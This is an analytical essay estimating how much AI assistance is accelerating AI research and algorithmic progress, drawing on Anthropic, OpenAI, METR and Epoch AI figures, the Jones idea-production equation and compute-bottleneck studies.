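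In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing the R&D Automation Index, a direct measure of how much of its research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains that the index sorts work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

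Claude's share of the work rose quickly, from 1% to 26% in six months, but this does not mean that research sped up 26-fold. If the work that Claude led had needed no human time, and the rest had needed as much as before, people could have done everything in 74% of the time, a 1.35x speed-up. Supervision takes some time, which lowers that figure, and the AL3 work probably saves some, which raises it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company plans to host evaluators and give them access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own employees, so outsiders may be able to check the ratings later.

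OpenAI's evidence points the same way. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 figure from OpenAI, that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. That share must have been at most 1% at the start, and it measures how much compute OpenAI uses for AI help, which may be a poor guide to how much OpenAI benefits from it.

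### From a researcher's output to research effort

Kwa uses Anthropic's figure of an 8x increase in code output to estimate the increase in research effort. He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work substitute moderately well (σ = 1), the researcher's total output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

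The estimated increase in total output is about the same for other values of σ, because how much code people chose to write reflects how much it was worth to them. If code were a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.3), people would have shifted their time to other work, and they would write 8x as much code only if AI made coding about 114 times faster. They would then spend 3.5% of their time on code, and their total output would be 2.6 times what it was. If code were an excellent substitute (σ = 3), people would spend almost all their time coding, so a 4.2x speed-up would be enough to write 8x as much code, and total output would be 3.1 times what it was. Kwa considers the first case implausible because he doubts that Anthropic's researchers spend so little time on code.

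The result is more sensitive to how valuable the code is. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the 8x by 1.8 lowers the estimate to about 2x. Kwa settles on 2.5x, though he says some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

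Research effort also depends on compute, and AI help does not give researchers more chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which effort is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output multiplies effort by 2.8^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling effort would take a 3.5-fold rise in output. The exponents are another guess. A researcher who uses AI to waste fewer experiments would also get more out of the same compute.

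The next table applies the formula to several estimates. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to effort, which overstates the speedup if ideas are getting harder to find. It uses the running example's 1.13 orders of magnitude a year as the rate without AI help, because the 3x yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from models released up to 2023, when AI contributed little to research.

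| Source of the estimate | Researcher's output | Effort multiplier (M) | Growth of effective compute (orders a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.4x | 1.2 | 1.23 |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2x | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic | 2.5x | 1.7 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4x | 2.1 | 1.68 |

Anthropic's judgement of its overall pace falls inside this range. In April 2026, the Mythos Preview system card put the speed-up from AI well short of a lasting doubling of the pace of progress, and said that most of it was in engineering, with less in research judgement. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not yet believe that it was twice as fast. This can be consistent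 with staff saying they produce 4x as much, because a fourfold gain in people's output gives an effort multiplier of 2.1 at most, and Anthropic thinks the fourfold figure is itself too high.

### Where AI now stands in the human range

On well-specified tasks with a score to improve, AI is already at or above the top of the human range. Mythos Preview reached 52x on the training-code test, far more than a skilled person reaches in a working day. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recent system cards show that AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but fail most of the complex debugging problems.

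Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem in early 2026, had taken a wrong turn. It showed each Claude model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with what the researcher did. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20%.

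Anthropic also gave agents a whole research problem, on how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. Agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas there were usable but that most amounted to adjusting settings.

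An AI can beat experts at speeding up code and still lose four times out of five to a researcher who has chosen well, so no single position in the human range describes it. The effort multiplier is more useful than any test for calculating the crossing time, because it already averages over these skills, weighting each by how much it matters in research.

If the multiplier rises geometrically, an AI whose multiplier is m is a fraction ln m / ln S of the way up the human range, where S is the multiplier at the top. If S is 5 and today's multiplier is 1.5, AI is about a quarter of the way up. A multiplier of 1.2 would put it about a tenth of the way up, and 2.1 almost halfway. These positions are illustrations that depend on the assumed geometric rise and on S being 5.

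In the running example, AI that is a quarter of the way up the human range has 1.5 orders of magnitude to go. That takes about 9 months if the multiplier keeps rising geometrically to 5, compared with 16 months at the constant rate.

### Whether AI capability has grown faster

If AI help has raised the growth rate of effective compute, AI models should now be improving faster than they used to. One measure of improvement is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The best score rose about 9 points a year from March 2023 (GPT-4, 125.8) to December 2024 (OpenAI's o1, 142.3), and about 16 points a year from August 2025 (GPT-5, 150) to September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 167).

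Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later fit to data up to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index has therefore risen at a roughly steady rate while AI came to write most of Anthropic's code.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds in Epoch AI's data that the index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. If gains in algorithmic efficiency raise the index as much as equal gains in training compute, the running example's effective compute growth of 1.13 orders of magnitude a year would raise it 17 points a year without AI help. An effort multiplier of 1.5 would raise it 20 or 21 points a year, and a multiplier of 2 would raise it 24. The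 observed rise of 14 to 16 points a year is slightly below even the figure without AI help.

That is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a large speed-up lasting a year or more. Models with more training compute are usually newer and have better algorithms, so the 6.5 may include gains that came from algorithms rather than compute. If the true figure were half as large, the index's recent rise would correspond to about 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, much faster than in the running example.

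METR's time horizon, another measure of capability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole period since 2019. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic gives a doubling time of about four months, down from seven.

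Like the index, the time horizon shows faster growth from 2024 on, but it cannot show whether growth sped up again in 2026. METR estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The measurement therefore becomes unreliable in the same months that Anthropic's staff began to report the largest gains.

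### How a large uplift and a steady index can both be true

The largest gains are recent, and models take months to build. Kwa puts Anthropic's code output per person at 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Under his assumptions, these figures imply effort multipliers of about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8. In the running example, the three quarters would add 0.2 orders of magnitude to effective compute, or 3 points on the index, on top of the 13 points it would have gained anyway. If the help takes six months to reach a released model, the gain by the middle of 2026 would be only half a point. That is too small to detect, since Claude Opus 4.8 alone scores a point more than Opus 4.7.

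The index also depends on the sum of compute growth and algorithmic progress. If training compute grew 3x a year instead of 4.5x, its growth would fall from 0.65 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. If AI multiplied research effort on algorithms by 1.4, it would make up the difference almost exactly, and the index would keep the same slope despite this considerable help.

AI may also improve only part of what makes training efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a method whose total compute is the sum of what its two parts use, where AI improves only one part. Suppose each part uses half the compute. If AI cuts the first part's compute tenfold, the total falls to 55% of what it was, and algorithmic efficiency rises to 1.8 times its original level. A hundredfold cut raises it to 1.98 times. Amdahl's law applies to the algorithms too, so efficiency grows in a spurt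 that stops unless AI starts to improve the other part. The NanoGPT agents, which mostly adjusted settings on code that others had designed, may be an example.

The paper also divides the reported uplift by the rise in capability behind it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. Even if AI had no effect on output in early 2025 and multiplied it by 4 by 2026, each point would have added only about 9%, less than the roughly 15% that the paper estimates a self-sustaining acceleration would need. The 4x figure comes from an answer about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and it measures people's output. Converting output to effort with Greenblatt's exponent lowers the 9% to about 5%.

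### Why faster growth alone would not prove feedback

The index started to rise faster in April 2024, ten months before Anthropic launched Claude Code. At that time Claude wrote at most a few per cent of the company's code, so AI help cannot explain much of the change. A likelier cause is that developers began training models with large amounts of reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct answers), which produced the first reasoning models later that year. A new method can raise the growth rate for years without any help from AI. Forecasters who attribute the higher growth rate to AI speeding up AI research would expect it to keep rising, when it may have settled at a higher constant level.

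More compute for experiments has a similar effect. Kwa considers a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years while AI raises researchers' output 3.5 times. Research effort grows 5.1-fold, but AI accounts for only a factor of 2, and the rest comes from buying chips. A company that credited the whole increase to AI would overestimate the multiplier by a factor of about 2.5.

To separate the causes, a forecaster needs to know how fast research inputs grew as well as how fast models improved. If algorithmic efficiency started growing faster while the numbers of staff and experiment chips grew no faster than before, AI help would be the natural explanation. The companies hold most of this information. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running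 AI for research. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR say the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the calculation.

A company could measure that link more directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of AI help or experiment compute and comparing how much each team improves the algorithms. The paper describes this experiment as expensive and suggests instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge a team's results more soberly than the people who enjoy using the tools.

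## Allowing for harder ideas and limited compute for experiments

In the estimates so far, algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research effort. The real speed-up is probably smaller because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. The supply of compute for testing ideas also limits how much extra labour can achieve.

### How effort turns into algorithmic progress

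Economists who study invention often use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Applied to AI research, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency (A) rises, L is total research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The two exponents have these meanings:

- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort adds at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 it gives only 1.41 times the progress, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter.
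- β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas get as A rises. At β = 0 they get no harder. At β = 0.5, every fourfold gain in A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Effort therefore has to grow by a / r orders of magnitude a year, where a is the yearly growth of A in orders of magnitude and r = λ/β is the returns to research. To keep algorithmic efficiency growing 3x a year, effort has to grow 3x a year if r is 1 and 9x a year if r is 0.5.

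Effort has grown about that fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that total staff at the leading developers grew 2x to 3x a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI chips grow about 3.3x a year. A forecaster who projects the 3x growth in algorithmic efficiency forward therefore assumes that companies will keep tripling their research effort every year, or that AI will make up the difference.

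A single increase in effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose a company doubles its effort overnight, on top of its usual growth, and both exponents are 0.5. Growth in algorithmic efficiency jumps from 3x a year to 4.7x. The company then gets through the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls to 3.8x after one year, 3.4x after two and eventually back to 3x. The lasting gain is algorithms twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, a lead of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about three months of progress at the running example's 1.13 orders a year. To keep growth above 3x, effort has to keep growing faster than it used to, so AI raises the growth rate only while the effort multiplier (M) keeps rising fast enough.

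### The running example with harder ideas

Suppose the effort multiplier rises geometrically from 1 at the bottom of the human range to 5 at the top. Suppose also that both exponents are 0.5, training compute grows 4.5x a year, and staff and experiment compute together keep growing 3x a year. The Jones equation then gives the growth rate at any point.

For example, AI is halfway up the range after 0.82 years. By then, staff and experiment compute have grown by a factor of 2.46, and AI multiplies effort by 2.24, so total effort is 5.5 times its starting level. Algorithmic efficiency is 2.92 times its starting level. Its growth rate has therefore risen by a factor of (5.5 / 2.92)^0.5, or 1.37, from 0.48 to 0.66 orders of magnitude a year. Adding 0.65 for training compute gives 1.31 orders of magnitude a year.

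The next table repeats this calculation in small steps and adds up the results over each quarter of the range. It also covers a case in which staff and experiment compute stop growing at the start, so all further growth in effort comes from AI. In both cases, the training compute of the largest models still grows 4.5x a year. All figures are illustrative.

| Part of the range (orders of magnitude) | Effort multiplier (middle) | Speed of algorithmic progress, outside effort grows 3x a year | Time | Speed of algorithmic progress, outside effort stops growing | Time |
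|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 5.1 months | 0.98 | 5.4 months |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.8 | 1.29 | 4.7 months | 0.95 | 5.4 months |
| 1 to 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.45 | 4.5 months | 0.92 | 5.5 months |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4.1 | 1.60 | 4.2 months | 0.89 | 5.6 months |
| Whole range | | | 18.5 months | | 21.9 months |

The speeds are relative to the start of the crossing. With outside growth, the crossing takes about 1.5 years, compared with 1.2 years when progress rises in proportion to effort and 1.8 years at the constant rate. Harder ideas cancel more than half of the time saved by AI help. If outside growth stops, the crossing takes about 1.8 years, slightly longer than the simple division gives. If AI also does not help at all, it takes 2.1 years.

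A company's staff could also see a larger speedup from AI than its growth charts show. At the top of the range in the first case, taking AI away would cut the speed of algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.2, the square root of 5. But algorithmic progress is only 1.7 times as fast as it was at the start, because the remaining ideas are harder.

### When the constant rate is too fast

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency falls whenever effort from all sources grows more slowly than a / r. If E is how many times greater total effort is at the end of the crossing than at the start, and effort grows steadily, the constant-rate estimate is too fast when:

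log10(E) < a × T / r

T is the crossing time at the constant rate. In the running example, a × T is 0.48 × 1.77, or 0.84, so if r is 1, total effort has to grow sevenfold during the crossing to keep the old pace.

If staff and experiment compute triple every year, they provide the whole sevenfold increase, and any help from AI makes the crossing faster. If they grow 1.5x a year, they provide a factor of 2, and AI has to provide the remaining factor of 3.4. If they stop growing, AI has to provide the whole sevenfold increase. An effort multiplier of 5 at the top of the range is too small for that, so the crossing in the last column of the table is slower than the division implies.

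A wider range is harder to cross at the old pace because effort has to keep growing for longer. If the range is 4 orders of magnitude, crossing it at the constant rate takes 3.5 years, and total effort has to grow 49-fold.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the log growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the log growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes 3x a year for each and gets r = 1. The estimate depends heavily on the figure for algorithmic efficiency. If effort grew 3x a year, algorithmic growth of 2.5x would imply r = 0.8, and Anson Ho's guess of 10x would imply r = 2.1.

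This method works only if the growth rate has settled down. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the open-source chess program Stockfish to show how far off it can be. They measured progress by how much less compute the program needed to reach a given strength, and effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. From 2013 to 2024, efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, which gives r = 2.4. When they fitted the full Jones equation to 255 data points, allowing for random jumps such as Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020, r was 0.83.

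The same paper estimates r in four other fields, using one average rate of progress for each and measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers. Because there was so little data, the estimates also depend on broad prior assumptions about the exponents.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
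| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 (data needed to learn a task) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

The ranges for the first four fields run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, but they don't account for the risk that the measure of effort was wrong. Erdil and colleagues found that the usual measure of research effort had no statistically significant effect on productivity in the American economy as a whole, so even the sign of the relationship depended on prior belief.

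None of the five fields is language modeling, but their results help set the exponents in the running example. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, so many pairs of exponents fit equally well. Stockfish is the only case in the table where effort and efficiency varied enough to estimate the exponents separately, giving λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. The value of 0.5 used here for both exponents is close to those estimates, though a chess program tested by volunteers may be a poor guide to training language models.

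r matters less than one might expect for a crossing as short as two years. The next table keeps λ at 0.5 and varies β. The first time column assumes outside effort keeps growing just fast enough to maintain the old 3x a year.

| Returns to research (r) | Yearly growth of effort behind the old rate | Crossing if that growth continues | Crossing if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9x | 19.1 months | 24.7 months |
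| 1 | 3x | 18.5 months | 21.9 months |
| 2 | 1.7x | 18.1 months | 19.9 months |

If outside growth continues, r changes the crossing time by only a month, because the gains from AI have little time to fade. λ matters more because it sets how strongly progress responds immediately. With λ and β both at 1, r is still 1, but the crossing takes 17 months. If outside growth stops, r changes the crossing time by five months. A low r means that past progress depended heavily on the growth that has now ended.

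The estimates may also attribute to researchers some progress that came from compute. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting authors and left out experiment compute. Their figures imply that the number of authors grew about 1.9x a year. If experiment compute grew 3.3x a year over the same period, and effort depended on labour and compute with the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 used earlier, then effort grew 2.4x a year and the simple ratio falls from 1.45 to about 1.0.

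Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles. It starts from the figure of 1.4 for computer vision and argues that this misses two things. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which could raise r by up to 2x. New abilities that a pure efficiency measure doesn't count could plausibly raise it by another 2x. That gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which the report lowers to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stops growing.

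The lower range applies if a company's supply of experiment compute stalls, and the higher range if it keeps growing. A forecaster who uses the higher range should also raise the growth rate a, because the improvements that raise r also make A grow faster. The figure of 3x a year covers only the main training run, so combining it with a broad estimate of r would count the extra improvements in r but not in a.

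### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Forethought's reduction for fixed hardware is a judgement, and the correct reduction depends on how well extra research labour can make up for missing compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, used earlier for code and other work, measures this. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on effort, however much labour AI supplies. The formula used earlier, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, assumes σ = 1.

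The table shows the effort multiplier when AI raises researchers' output and experiment compute stays fixed. Labour's starting weight stays at 0.55. The figures are illustrative.

| σ | Output 2.5x | Output 10x | Output 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 41 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At today's gains of perhaps 2.5x, values of σ from 0.5 to 2.58 give similar answers, so current surveys are little help in determining which is right. The answers diverge later in the crossing. At σ = 0.5, the effort multiplier could never exceed 2.2, and the crossing would take 20 months if the multiplier rose geometrically to that ceiling. At σ = 0, AI help would add nothing, and the crossing would take the full 21 months.

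Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated each company's yearly staff, wages, compute and price of compute, giving 27 observations. If a company does its research as cheaply as possible, σ is the percentage by which its compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

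The test has two versions. In the first, research uses compute directly. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with 2.58% more compute per employee, so σ is 2.58 and compute can easily replace people.

The second version assumes that research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, so the input is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Training runs have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not shift their spending towards people. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless unless the company can also run more large experiments.

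Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two. The first uses better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first were correct.

The data are also thin. The authors could not observe research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but changes over time would distort both answers. The second answer is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant in their data. The fixed ratio also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the equation, which leaves little variation for wages to explain and probably pulls σ towards zero.

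The first answer is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks left the results qualitatively unchanged, and the first version's estimate stayed well above 1 in most of them. But it fell to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive.

### Replies to the compute bottleneck

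Forethought gives several reasons why fixed hardware might slow research less than the second version implies:

- More efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.
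- Research could move towards methods that need few large experiments, such as better prompts, or software that lets a model use tools.

The first reason fails if experiments must be close to frontier size. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm raises the effective compute of experiments and of the frontier training run by the same factor. A company that can train last year's model on a laptop also has a much larger model to improve this year, so the number of frontier-size experiments it can run stays the same.

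The second reason is stronger, but only if AI makes extrapolation better over time. If researchers can always learn what they need from a model a thousand times smaller than the frontier, they can run a thousand times as many experiments, but the company already had that advantage when its past progress was measured. To ease the compute bottleneck during the crossing, AI would have to learn from ever smaller experiments. The disagreement is therefore about whether capable AI researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones better than people can now. This also makes the third reason important, because AI that designs better experiments gets more information from each unit of compute.

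Using AI for coding can also reduce the compute left for experiments, since the coding models run on the same kinds of chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute used for internal coding, but it did not give the share itself. If the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, and the rest of the compute went to experiments, experiments lost about a tenth of their compute. With the exponents of 0.55 for researchers' output and 0.45 for experiment compute, that would reduce research effort by about 5%, and a 9% rise in researchers' output would make up for it. If the share rose from 0.5% to 50%, researchers would need to produce 1.8 times as much to make up for the loss.

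The rise suggests that OpenAI found coding help more valuable than the experiments it displaced, since a company would presumably not make that trade otherwise. The rise also means that research effort at OpenAI is now growing faster than when researchers measured the 3x rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves this out of its estimate of r, on the grounds that running AI for research is probably still a small part of research spending.

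### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which algorithms are best. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The fitted trend gives about 77 times at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared. A comparison at only the modest level would have shown about a tenth of that gain, and a smaller advantage might not have shown up at all.

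Some improvements do transfer from small experiments to large ones. The choice of optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model during training) and later refinements to the Transformer saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale the researchers tested. AI agents that had the chips to run many small experiments but few large ones could find such improvements quickly. They would still need large experiments to find new designs whose benefits appear only at the frontier.

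*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the same research yields algorithmic progress in the main training run of about 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at the frontier. On these estimates, about 44% of the frontier gain, measured in orders of magnitude, would have appeared without larger training runs. The rest came from algorithms that work better as compute grows.

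Suppose AI can speed up only that 44%, while the rest continues at its old pace because training compute keeps growing. With harder ideas as before, the crossing in the running example then takes about 20 months instead of 18.5. The constant-rate estimate of 21 months is almost right in this case, even though the effort multiplier still rises to 5 by the end.

Another explanation for the pattern would make the bottleneck weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because compute kept growing. They had little reason to look for designs that would make the best use of a fixed number of chips, or ones that needed far more compute than anyone would soon have. If compute growth slowed, people and AI systems could look for algorithms suited to the chips they had, and progress might slow less than the historical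 record suggests. The comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM cannot settle this, because people developed both designs while compute was growing.

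## Adding the effect of AI on compute growth

So far, the running example has assumed that training compute grows 4.5x a year, however much AI improves. But AI could raise that growth rate too. Better AI attracts customers and investors, whose money buys more chips. AI could also help engineers design better chips, and AI and robots could eventually manufacture chips more quickly or cheaply.

Extra compute shortens the crossing only if a developer can train a model with it before the crossing ends. If ideas get harder to find and the effort multiplier rises to 5, the crossing in the example takes 18.5 months. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), so chips that start work after about month 15 come too late. Investors have paid for bigger training runs for years because they expected AI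 to improve, so the 4.5x growth rate already includes some of this feedback. A forecaster should count only growth beyond that rate.

### How fast compute is growing now

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was about 6x. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

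Training compute for the leading language models has grown faster than that, at about 5x a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. A developer whose largest training run grows faster than its chip supply has to give that run a bigger share of its compute.

A developer has some room to grow its largest training run faster than its total compute by giving the run a larger share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. If a developer's total compute grew 2.5x a year and its largest run 4.5x, the run's share would grow 1.8x a year. It would rise from 10% to about 28% during a crossing of 21 months. A range 4 orders of magnitude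 wide takes 3.5 years to cross at the constant rate, and by then the share would be nearly 80%. So the largest run could probably keep growing 4.5x a year through a short crossing, but a long one would leave little room to raise its share further.

Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, which grew about 1.5x a year. At that rate, a three-month run would become a six-month run over 21 months, and each new model would start helping with research later. If developers kept runs at three months, training compute would grow about 3x a year, and crossing the human range at that constant rate would take 25 months.

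### More money for chips

AI companies' revenue rises within months when AI improves. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both 2026 figures come from unnamed sources, so they are less certain.

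*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI companies' revenue grows around 3x a year but notes that outside investment pays for most of their spending. Investors' expectations can change quickly. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The large cloud companies buy most of the chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results.

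Turning the money into a better model takes longer. The developer has to order chips, wait for delivery, install them in a data centre with enough power, and then train the model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chipmakers need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about once a year. Fortune reported that Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was 106% higher than a year earlier, so the estimate still looks reasonable. Epoch AI's newer growth rate of 2.5x a year implies about nine months. If training takes another three months, money that arrives at the start of a crossing could produce a model trained on a much larger stock of chips after roughly a year. It takes longer if the developer also has to put up a building or connect a new power supply.

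A single developer, including the leading one, can grow its compute faster by outbidding others for chips. Epoch AI says demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so in the short run extra money mostly moves chips from one buyer to another. If every developer raises its bids at once, most of the extra money goes into higher prices.

The quickest way to get more training compute is to take it from other uses. Suppose a developer wants its largest training run to grow 6x in a year instead of 4.5x, which takes a third more compute. If the run would otherwise have used a tenth of the research compute, experiments lose only about 4% of theirs, and the only unavoidable delay is the training itself. But developers presumably give most of their compute to experiments because they find them more valuable than a larger training run, so better AI would also have to change that judgement.

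### Better chips and more factories

Davidson and colleagues, writing for Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software, which produces better AI that improves them further. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough.

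| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it could keep AI progress accelerating alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | 65% | 6 orders |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 orders |

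The feedback loops that are most likely to keep accelerating also have the longest delays. The chances of continued acceleration apply once AI has automated the work, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Software alone has room to grow by several times the width of the human range, so physical limits should not affect AI's crossing of that range.

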